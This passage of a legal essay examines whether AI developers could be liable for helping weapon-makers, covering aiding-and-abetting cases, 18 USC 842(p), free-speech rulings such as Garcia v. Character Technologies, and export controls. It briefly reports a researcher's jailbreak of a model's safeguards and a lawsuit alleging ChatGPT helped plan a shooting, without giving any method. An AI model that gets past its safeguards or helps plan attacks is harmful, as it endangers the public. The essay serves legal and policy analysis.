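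Each supplier dealt repeatedly with customers whose identity it knew. Tesch's firm supplied the SS for years, Van Anraat sent Iraq about 20 shipments of thiodiglycol, and the Belgian case involved 24 deliveries. Repetition mattered because it gave the suppliers time to learn what was happening and then another chance to stop. When Van Anraat claimed that he had been trying to get out of further deliveries, the appeal court replied that he could simply have said no.

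Concealment also counted heavily against him. If he had believed he was selling to textile factories, he would have had no reason to invent a fuel additive. In Hamburg the prosecutor likewise asked why two competent businessmen were so reluctant to admit that they knew the size of the deliveries to Auschwitz. In Antwerp the false paperwork seems to have been the offence itself.

The two war crimes cases had evidence of the intended use that the Belgian case lacked. Tesch's employees said he knew about the gassings, and Van Anraat dealt directly with the people making the gas. As far as anyone showed, the Belgian firms' buyers were paint makers. American courts have weighed similar evidence. They convicted the morphine seller in *Direct Sales*, which had filled orders too large for any honest doctor, and cleared the sugar sellers in *Falcone*.

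### Unknown users and information

A developer of a general-purpose model normally lacks all of this evidence about its millions of users. The number of questions a user asks would not reveal a poisoner either, because he may need only a few dozen answers. Weinbacher's lawyer made much the same argument about the quantity of gas and lost, but if the court believed the staff, his client's firm had been told what the gas was for. A developer is seldom told what a particular user intends.

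A Dutch prosecutor might try to rely on conditional intent. If a company expects somebody to misuse its model and releases it anyway, it has arguably accepted a considerable chance of a crime. The company would answer that the chance was small, or that it added safeguards because it did not accept that chance. Van Anraat and Kouwenhoven both knew which regime they were supplying, so neither case tested whether a supplier can accept the chance of a crime by an unknown person among millions. No Dutch court appears to have decided this for an AI model.

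A model supplies information instead of material, but this difference matters less in law than one might expect. The Dutch criminal code punishes anyone who deliberately provides "opportunity, means or information" for a serious crime. The help does not have to be indispensable. *Aiding and abetting and causation in the commission of international crimes* (Sluiter and Yau, 2019) describes a relatively low threshold, under which the help must have had some effect, such as making the crime easier. The presiding judge at Van Anraat's first trial rejected in advance the excuse that Iraq would have managed without him.

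It would be harder to prove that an AI developer contributed to a weapon than it was to prove Van Anraat's contribution. Iraq used up its thiodiglycol and had to order more, whereas a weapon-maker needs to learn a technique only once. Investigators could count the tonnes that Van Anraat shipped, and the court found that Iraq had depended on him entirely since 1985. A developer with several capable rivals could argue that nobody depended on its model, and could cite the mixed results of the laboratory trials to argue that the model's answers had no effect.

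The Dutch judges did not require proof that Van Anraat's thiodiglycol had ended up in a particular bomb. Workers at the plant had mixed it with other suppliers' thiodiglycol during production, and an expert could only say that some of it had very probably ended up in the munitions. The court accepted this and said that it did not need mathematical proof. Records of a hosted model's conversations could be better evidence, since they would show exactly what the weapon-maker asked and what answers he received.

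The comparison with Van Anraat is even weaker for developers that publish their models' weights. They have more in common with the Japanese manufacturers at the start of his supply chain. Those manufacturers knew that the chemical could become poison gas and said so, but they were selling to a middleman who planned to give a false destination.

### The flagged customer

The comparison is strongest when a developer keeps serving a customer after its staff have read and understood his conversations. The developer then knows about this particular customer, and each new answer corresponds to a new delivery. It may also have clearer evidence of the customer's purpose than Van Anraat had of Iraq's, because the customer may have stated it in writing. If a manager then removes the reviewer's notes or changes the reason on file, a prosecutor would also have evidence of concealment.

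The developer could still argue that it treated him like any other subscriber and did not want him to succeed, though Tesch may not have wanted the killings either. An American court would give the argument about equal treatment more weight than the judges in Hamburg or The Hague did, at least on a charge of aiding and abetting, because the Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold companies liable for selling on ordinary terms. The chemical cases are a closer match under an assistance clause that requires only knowledge.

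Van Anraat could simply have stopped his deliveries, and the developer could likewise have closed the account. A company that had published its model's weights would not have had that option.

Drosihn's acquittal suggests how a court might treat the people inside the company. A moderator who reports the customer but has no power to close his account is in much the same position as Drosihn. A manager who reads her report and could close the account but leaves it open is closer to Weinbacher. The prosecutor could also use her report to show what the manager knew, whereas the prosecutor in Hamburg had no such written report.

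## Can publishing weapons-relevant information be a crime?

An AI model supplies information rather than a chemical like the one Van Anraat sold. Since 1999 the United States has had a separate offence, section 842(p) of Title 18, that can apply to anyone who teaches people how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information on how to do so. Weapons of mass destruction include any weapon involving a germ or toxin, and any weapon meant to kill or seriously injure people with toxic chemicals. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

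### Intent and knowledge

The offence has two branches, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) quotes in full. The first makes it a crime to teach or distribute the information intending that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence, even if the offender has no particular reader in mind. The second makes it a crime to give the information to a person "knowing that such person intends to use" it for a federal crime of violence, even if the offender does not want the crime to happen.

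A chemist who writes a textbook explaining how poison gases work commits no offence under section 842(p), even if she is sure that some reader will one day misuse it. If she posts a chapter on an extremist forum, hoping that readers will attack somebody, she violates the first branch. If a student tells her that he plans to gas his classmates and she keeps answering his questions, she violates the second, even if the plan appals her.

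A hosted model's conversation with an identified user is a lot like the chemist's conversation with her student. If a user tells a chatbot he wants to poison people, and a moderator reads this and leaves his account open, the company knows his intent when the model next explains something to him. The company might argue that software wrote the answers and no employee chose to teach him. But the section covers distribution "by any means", and somebody at the company chose to keep the service running.

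The second branch also avoids some problems with the assistance clauses. It covers help to a lone individual who plans to attack people with a toxin, which the clause in section 175(a) does not. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the information helped him or that he used it.

A developer that publishes weights usually knows nothing about the plans of the people who download them, so the second branch usually does not apply. The first branch requires criminal intent, which an ordinary developer lacks. A prosecutor would also have to persuade a court that model weights, which are billions of numbers, are "information pertaining to" the making of a weapon. The section's words "in whole or in part" would help the prosecutor make that argument. Britain's weapons training offence is stricter, since it covers instruction to the public unless the defendant's purpose was wholly unrelated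 to terrorism.

The main limit on both branches is the crime that the recipient has in mind. Section 16 of Title 18 defines a crime of violence as an offence that has the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. A second part of the definition covered felonies that carry a substantial risk of force, but the Supreme Court struck it down as too vague in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). A plan to kill people with a toxin should still count, because the Court held in *Delligatti v. United States* (2025) that knowingly causing death or injury involves physical force. But making or keeping a toxin does not require force, so a user who only wanted to stockpile one might not be planning a crime of violence. The assistance clauses are broader because they cover help with development and possession.

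### The 1997 report

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, somebody posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it an offence to distribute bomb-making information if the distributor "intends or knows" that people will probably use it for a crime. The Senate approved her proposal, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from the bill and told the Attorney General to study the problem instead.

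The resulting study by the US Department of Justice (1997) found that such information was widely available. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications devoted largely to it, and one website listed more than 110 texts. Some of the sources were respectable. A suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted copying a bomb from a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a murderer. Four members of a Minnesota tax protest group learned how to make ricin from a mail-order pamphlet and were convicted under section 175. Whoever sold them the pamphlet appears not to have been prosecuted.

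The Department thought that existing law left gaps. Aiding and abetting requires a completed crime and a helper who wants it to succeed, and selling a manual to the public would probably never be enough. But Feinstein's wording was too broad. It might make a publisher guilty for knowing that some unidentified reader would misuse a book, and almost anyone who published on the subject, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, could know that.

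The Department therefore proposed two separate offences, one based on intent and the other on knowledge of a particular recipient's plans. The second requires the distributor to know what the recipient intends now, rather than what he will eventually do. The Department explained that when a statute requires knowledge of a future event, the prosecutor usually has to prove that the defendant was practically certain it would happen. A moderator can seldom be that sure that a user will carry out an attack, but she may know that he intends to. The Department thought it would be enough for the distributor to be aware of a "high probability" that the recipient had a criminal plan. That is easier to prove than wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, which also requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth.

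Congress enacted most of this proposal in August 1999, a few months after the Columbine school shooting, but limited the offence to federal crimes of violence. The proposal had covered all federal crimes and some state ones.

The Department warned Congress about punishing people for knowing that somebody, somewhere, would misuse what they published, and Congress chose wording that avoids doing so. A developer could cite this history as evidence that general awareness of misuse is not enough for a conviction under section 842(p). It is weaker evidence about section 229(a)(2), which Congress passed separately.

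### The prosecutions

Prosecutors seem to have used section 842(p) rarely, though exact figures are hard to find. TRAC, a research group that publishes federal enforcement statistics, reports convictions under section 842 as a whole, and most of that section concerns the explosives trade.

The best-known cases involved people who sympathised with the violence. Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California, hosted a guide to explosives on his website. He pleaded guilty to distributing the information with criminal intent, and in 2003 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. Rodney Coronado, an animal rights activist with a previous conviction for arson, told an audience in San Diego how he had made a firebomb. A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2007. He then pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

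Jarrett Smith's case is the most like a chat with an identified user. In 2019 Smith, a soldier in Kansas, sent bomb-making instructions to an undercover FBI agent who had talked about attacking a politician in Texas. He pleaded guilty the next year and was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

None of these defendants was a company or a commercial publisher. All three pleaded guilty, so no appeals court ruled on the section's meaning in their cases. No court appears to have applied the section to an AI developer. Investigators would also have trouble testing a developer by posing as a terrorist, at least under the second branch, because the developer cannot know of a plan that does not exist.

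### Advocacy and instruction

A publisher accused of helping a weapon-maker would almost certainly rely on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader who advocated violence at a rally, the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Hardly any published text meets that test, since a reader may not act on it for months, if ever.

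*Brandenburg* does not protect instruction in the same way as advocacy. A chatbot that explains how to culture a germ isn't urging anyone to act. The US Department of Justice pointed to cases in which courts convicted people who had taught tax protesters how to file false returns, rejecting their argument that any crime was months away. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from a man who had sold instructions by mail for making the drug PCP.

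### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) dealt with a different question, whether a court may block the publication of dangerous information. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had used unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, and a federal judge issued an injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country build the bomb faster.

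That reasoning is very close to an argument from uplift, so the government would probably cite the case if it tried to block the release of a model's weights, but it is a weak precedent. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information during the magazine's appeal, and the article came out in November 1979. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. The judge also relied on a statute that covers nuclear weapons data even when a private person has worked it out independently, and no comparable statute covers biology or chemistry.

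The case did not decide whether Morland or the magazine had committed a crime. Courts are more suspicious of orders that prevent publication than of punishment afterwards, so a government that failed to stop a release could still prosecute the developer.

### A manual for hit men

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) comes closest to a developer's situation. Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry bought a copy and followed much of its advice when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

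Paladin was so confident of its free speech defence that, for the purposes of its motion to end the case, it agreed that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders, and that Perry had done so. It also said that it sold the book to novelists, police officers and people who enjoyed reading about crime. The trial judge ruled that the First Amendment protected Paladin despite what it had conceded.

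A federal appeals court reversed that decision in November 1997, relying partly on the Justice Department's report, which had criticised the trial judge's reasoning. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that intends to help murderers by giving them detailed instructions, and that the relatives could take their case to a jury. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

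An AI developer would not make Paladin's concession, and it would stress the appeals court's suggestion that the First Amendment may protect other publishers from liability if they merely foresaw or knew that somebody could misuse their information. The court also thought *Hit Man* had little purpose besides helping criminals, whereas a general-purpose model has many others. The closest equivalent to the book would be a model fine-tuned on poisons and advertised to people who wanted to poison someone.

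The case was also a civil one, and intent would be harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt, as a criminal conviction requires. The Justice Department expected most publishers to say that they meant well, and suggested looking at how they marketed their books and whether their profits depended on criminal customers. The evidence on both points would favour most AI companies.

### Papers on dangerous biology

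Scientists have published papers that worried security officials, apparently without being prosecuted. In 2001 researchers in Australia reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus had killed mice that were immune to the ordinary virus. Some people feared that the same method might make smallpox more dangerous. In 2005 a US health official asked a scientific journal not to publish a paper on how terrorists might poison the milk supply, calling it a road map for terrorists. The journal published it after a brief delay. There also appears to have been no prosecution over the bird flu studies of 2011.

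A developer could use this record to argue that governments have never treated openly published research as help with a weapon, but it cannot safely infer that publication is always legal. The mousepox researchers were trying to control a pest and the milk paper was written to improve security, so neither team had the intent or knowledge that the American offences require. Nobody is known to have used either paper to make a weapon. Prosecutors had no reason to bring a case, so courts had no chance to decide where the limit lies. Prosecutors also rarely announce the cases they decide not to bring.

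The record most helps a developer that publishes weights for general use, because that developer acted much as those scientists did, but it does little for one that kept answering someone it knew was making a weapon. If the mousepox team had coached a man who told them he wanted to start an epidemic, having already published the method would not have protected them.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

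Authors and publishers have free speech rights, but it is less clear whether anyone has such rights in a chatbot's answers. The chatbot has none because it isn't a person, so any free speech claim has to rest on the rights of its developer or of the users who want to read the answers.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what chatbots may tell people. The free speech organisation FIRE makes a similar argument in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and adds that private plaintiffs could use lawsuits to force developers to remove ideas the plaintiffs dislike. The digital rights group EFF emphasises that developers and users both make choices that shape a chatbot's words, and that users have a right to receive information.

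On the other side, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argues that a language model's output is not speech because the model generates text by statistical methods and does not intend to express anything. It draws an analogy to copyright law, which does not protect works without a human author. The clinic adds that treating output as speech would make it harder for courts and legislatures to deal with the harm chatbots do.

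Both sides have a point, but the argument from the user's rights seems strongest. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines has an interest in reading the answer whether or not anyone intended its exact words. The objection that nobody intended them carries more weight when a company claims the answer as its own expression, especially if it tells the court in the same case that it had no idea what the model would write.

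### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the company that made the chatbots. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument for the time being in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, without explaining why words generated by a language model express anything.

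She drew on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and lets the tool decide what is hateful. A developer that trains a model to behave in certain ways arguably makes more of the choices itself, and a better-prepared defendant could make that argument.

Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project said the order established that the outputs were not protected speech. That overstates it, since the judge only declined to rule for the company before hearing the evidence. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, criticised her for doubting that a chatbot's comments and answers are speech at all. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the order, which does not bind other judges.

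Another part of the order may worry AI companies more. Garcia claimed that Google had aided and abetted the start-up by supplying computing power. The judge let the claim proceed, partly because Google's internal reports had allegedly described dangers in the model the chatbots came from, which she thought could support an inference of actual knowledge. She also distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs. This was Florida civil law, and the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, but a prosecutor would find the reasoning useful.

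### Rulings since Garcia

Courts have continued to hear claims about AI output without settling whether it is speech. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss a case over false statements Google's AI made about the activist Robby Starbuck. Defamation law already allows people to sue over false speech, so the ruling would make sense whether or not AI output is speech. It suggests that a company may be liable for its model's words even if they are speech.

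In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticised the decision. If other courts extended it to chatbots, a model's refusals might have more protection than its answers.

A pending case has more in common with a weapons prosecution. In May 2026 the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available in public sources. The widow has replied that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield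 OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the First Amendment question yet.

### Are the weights speech?

A model's weights are less like ordinary speech than its answers are. Nobody can read them, and most people download them to run them, as they would any other program. A prosecutor would argue that publishing weights is more like distributing a machine than printing a book.

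The developer could reply that researchers learn from weights by studying and altering them, as they do from scientific data. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and distributing information is speech. Courts have also treated computer code as speech, including in disputes over encryption software.

Something can count as speech and still be regulated for what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. A court could treat model weights the same way, though no court appears to have decided whether they are speech.

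### Knowing help that takes the form of words

Even if a model's answers and weights are speech, the First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime. The Justice Department gave the example of a bank robber's accomplice who tells him the combination of the safe. The accomplice only spoke, but he is guilty, even if he found the combination in a newspaper. A developer that kept coaching a user after its staff had read about his plan would be in a similar position, at least if it meant to help him.

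It is harder to justify punishing people who know that their information will be used for a crime but do not intend it. The Department quoted the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who thought it a small restriction to forbid people to give information they want somebody to use for a crime, but a more serious one to forbid it when they have no such wish. The Department concluded that a narrow offence would probably still be constitutional, because speakers would only have to refuse particular people and could go on publishing for everybody else. A developer that hosts its model can likewise close an account. A developer that publishes its model's weights could avoid the risk only by not publishing them, and courts are most reluctant to punish speech when the only way to avoid punishment is not to publish.

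*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) gives prosecutors some help. The plaintiffs wanted to teach designated terrorist groups how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court accepted that this was speech but upheld the material support law's ban on it, even though the plaintiffs did not want to further terrorism. It was enough that they knew whom they were teaching. The Court also rejected their claim that the law was vague. But it stressed that the law left people free to speak independently about those groups, so the decision supports punishing a developer that helps a known recipient much more strongly than it supports punishing one that publishes to the world.

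The assistance clauses have one constitutional advantage over section 842(p) because they forbid help of every kind, not just information, and courts are generally less suspicious of laws that affect speech only incidentally. But the Supreme Court still scrutinized the material support law closely when the government applied it to teaching, and a developer could ask for the same scrutiny.

A developer could also ask the court to read the clauses narrowly. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a law against encouraging or inducing illegal immigration. Read literally, the law might have covered a grandmother who told her grandson to stay in the country. The Court avoided the free speech problem by interpreting the law to cover only people who intend to bring about a particular violation. Section 229(a)(2) also uses "induce", next to "assist", and a developer could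 argue that both verbs require intent, at least when the help consists of words. The prosecutor would reply that Congress wrote "knowingly" in section 229, and that requiring knowledge of a particular user's plan already protects ordinary publishers. That reply is probably good enough, but a prosecutor could not make it if the case relied only on the developer's general awareness of misuse.

These defences come from American law. In Britain or Germany, a developer would have to rely mainly on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows governments to restrict speech to prevent crime if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Judges there would readily uphold a conviction for knowingly coaching a poisoner, but a conviction for carelessly publishing a widely useful model would be much harder to justify as proportionate, especially if similar models were already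 available.

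## Could export law reach a model release?

Most of the offences discussed so far require the prosecutor to prove something about a weapon-maker's plans and what the developer knew of them. Export law can require less proof. The government decides in advance which transfers need its permission, and a company that makes one without permission breaks the law even if the recipient never harms anyone. The Antwerp court could therefore convict the Belgian solvent exporters without evidence that anybody had made a weapon. In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreigners from two AI models, and their developer switched both off for everyone within hours.

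### Licences and deemed exports

The main American export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department runs a stricter set for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

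Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on what the item is and where it is going. Commerce's control list covers know-how as well as objects. "Technology" in the EAR means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a company's proprietary information about producing ricin.

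BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Under this rule, a laboratory in Boston that explains a controlled process to a visiting Brazilian chemist has exported it to Brazil. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 734.15*, a "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection reveals the technology or source code, or when someone shares it in speech or writing.

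### The weapons rules

Two further rules concern chemical and biological weapons, and neither depends on the control list. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* forbids anyone to export an item without a licence if they know that somebody will use it to design, make or stockpile such weapons anywhere in the world. The rule covers any item "subject to the EAR", which includes most things of American origin. Knowledge is broader here than in the criminal statutes and includes awareness of a high probability of such use, which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard of the facts.

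BIS can also notify a company by letter that certain exports need a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of weapons use. This "is informed" letter binds the company even if the company doesn't know that anybody is making a weapon.

The other rule, *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), covers other kinds of help. US persons, including American companies, may not "support" the development or production of chemical or biological weapons in any country without a licence. Support includes performing any service "you know may assist or benefit" that work.

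The support rule fits hosted access better than the ban on exports does, because it doesn't require an export. If a company's staff have read a poisoner's conversations and let the model keep answering him, the company is performing a service that its staff know may assist him. The rule might even close the gap in the example of the man in Lyon, since section 744.6 does not specify who the weapon-maker is. A defence lawyer would still argue, citing *Bond*, that a toxin meant for one neighbour is not a biological weapon.

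Read literally, the words "may assist" come close to covering a developer that knows only that someone might misuse its service. On that reading, every company with a capable model would need a licence to sell subscriptions, and BIS does not appear to have applied the rule that way. The examples in the rule, such as financing, transporting and negotiating, mostly involve dealings with a particular customer.

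### Penalties

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules, or aids the breach, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can ban a company from exporting controlled items. It does not normally have to show intent to impose a civil penalty.

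To prove that a defendant acted "wilfully" and not just "knowingly", the prosecutor has to show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which section 229 does not require. A developer that had never thought about export law would therefore have a defence to the criminal charge. An "is informed" letter removes most of that defence, because a company that has read the letter and carries on can hardly say it thought it needed no licence.

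In a case based on a letter, the prosecutor has to prove only that the company received the letter, made an export that the letter covered, and knew that this was illegal. The prosecutor does not have to prove that a weapon existed, that the recipient wanted one, or that the model gave any uplift. Section 744.4 itself depends on what the exporter knew about the end use, but even it does not require a finished weapon. The difficult questions are whether what the company did was an export at all, and whether the government had the power to demand a licence for it.

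### Why publishing is different

A developer that publishes weights has a strong argument that most of these controls do not apply. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The rule lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. Section 744.4 applies only to items subject to the EAR, so it does not apply to published weights.

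If the same developer sent the same file privately to one foreign company, the exclusion would not apply. The transfer would be an export, and it would be illegal without a licence if the developer knew that the company wanted the model for weapons work. Export law therefore restricts giving a model to one foreigner more than giving it to everyone. The exclusion exists to protect open science, and a control on something already public achieves little, even though the result looks perverse if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from weapon-makers.

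The government could argue that the exclusion does not cover open-weight models whose licences restrict who may use them or how people may pass them on, because these are restrictions on further dissemination. The argument seems weak when anyone can download the file, and stronger when the developer approves each applicant. The exclusion also does not cover some encryption software, or files that let a machine produce a gun. BIS added the exception for gun files in 2020, after years of litigation between the State Department and Defense Distributed, a company that wanted to post such files online. In W.D. Tex.'s *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a later stage of that dispute, the government argued that the case was moot because the State Department no longer controlled the files. BIS could presumably write a similar exception for model weights.

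Under the support rule, the exclusion for published information applies to a paragraph about computer chips and does not limit the general ban on supporting weapons programmes. A developer that published a model for the benefit of a weapons programme it knew about might therefore still be liable, if publishing counts as a service. This would not affect the ordinary developer, who knows of no such programme.

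### The bird flu paper

Dutch officials once took a much stricter view of publication. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led the Dutch half of the 2011 research that made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. When he wanted to publish it in the American journal *Science*, the government told him he needed an export licence, because European Union rules control technology connected with dangerous viruses. He applied under protest in April 2012, received the licence within days, and published the paper. Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement in court.

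The EU export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a district court held that neither exemption covered the paper. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also thought that the work had a practical aim and added something new to what others had published. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

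The 2013 Dutch court asked whether the information was public before Fouchier published it. Under the American rule, publishing information takes it outside the regulations, and so does sending a manuscript to a journal in the hope of publication. On the Dutch court's approach, a developer could not avoid needing a licence by arguing that uploading its weights would make them public. But the licence requirement would apply only if the weights were controlled technology, and a general-purpose model is much harder to fit into that category than a paper about one dangerous virus. The judgment also has little value as a precedent because the appeals court annulled it.

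### Professor Roth

An American academic has gone to prison for sharing controlled information with foreigners. John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to technical data from the project, and took related material on a lecture trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years.

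Roth's offences were under the State Department's rules for military technology, but they work in much the same way. The prosecutors had to prove that he acted wilfully, but not that either student wanted to harm the United States or that anybody in China or Iran had built a drone with the data. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that wilfulness required Roth to know that his conduct was unlawful, but not that the data was on the official list of military items. A university official had warned him about the rules, which made his knowledge much easier to prove.

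The closest equivalent to Roth's case at an AI company would be a manager who gave foreign colleagues controlled test results after the company's lawyers had told her she needed a licence. She could be guilty even if the colleagues were working on safeguards. A public release is much less like Roth's case, because he passed restricted data to people he knew.

### Code as speech

In the 1990s the US government required licences for exporting encryption software, and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, because it let officials decide in advance what he could publish, with too few limits on their discretion. The court then withdrew the opinion so a larger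 panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* never became a binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence, but would need one for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left the rules in place and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the relaxed version.

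If Commerce tried to keep a developer's weights off the internet, the developer would cite both cases. Commerce would reply, as in the DVD case, that a licence requirement would be aimed at what the weights do. *Junger* permits that reply, since the court accepted that code's function matters when a judge decides how much regulation to allow. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion has less legal authority but identifies the more serious problem for Commerce, which is that officials would have discretion to grant or refuse permission to publish.

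### The order of 12 June

The first real test involved models whose weights the developer had not released. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week, while offering the less restricted Mythos 5 only to selected customers. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government. The worry was about cyber attacks, not chemical or biological weapons.

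At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes the company as calling the order a "misunderstanding". The company also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme to vet advanced models before release.

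The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that the government already knew about, and that other public models could find them too.

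Commerce had used "is informed" letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

### Was access an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cited, and neither fits well.

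One was BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It covers only military intelligence, for a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela or for military intelligence bodies that belong to them. BIS can demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with such users. The letter did not specify the military intelligence use or explain why the risk justified cutting off a Canadian programmer or a Dutch student.

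The other provision was section 4817 of Title 50, on emerging technologies. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on such a technology by informing a company that it needs a licence. But the power covers technologies that the government has identified as essential to national security, through an interagency process that includes public comment. If nobody had put Anthropic's models through that process, the provision was little help to Commerce.

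Even with a suitable provision, Commerce could act only if there was an export. The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners in the United States, but a customer of a hosted model receives neither weights nor source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 note by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. According to the note, BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it or receive its code.

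Commerce's best reply would probably have been that a user can distill a model, which means training a copy on its answers to a huge number of questions. If enough access lets a rival reproduce the model, access starts to look like a transfer. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. This is a good answer to an order covering every user, but it would be less persuasive against an order aimed at a company that Commerce had caught distilling the model.

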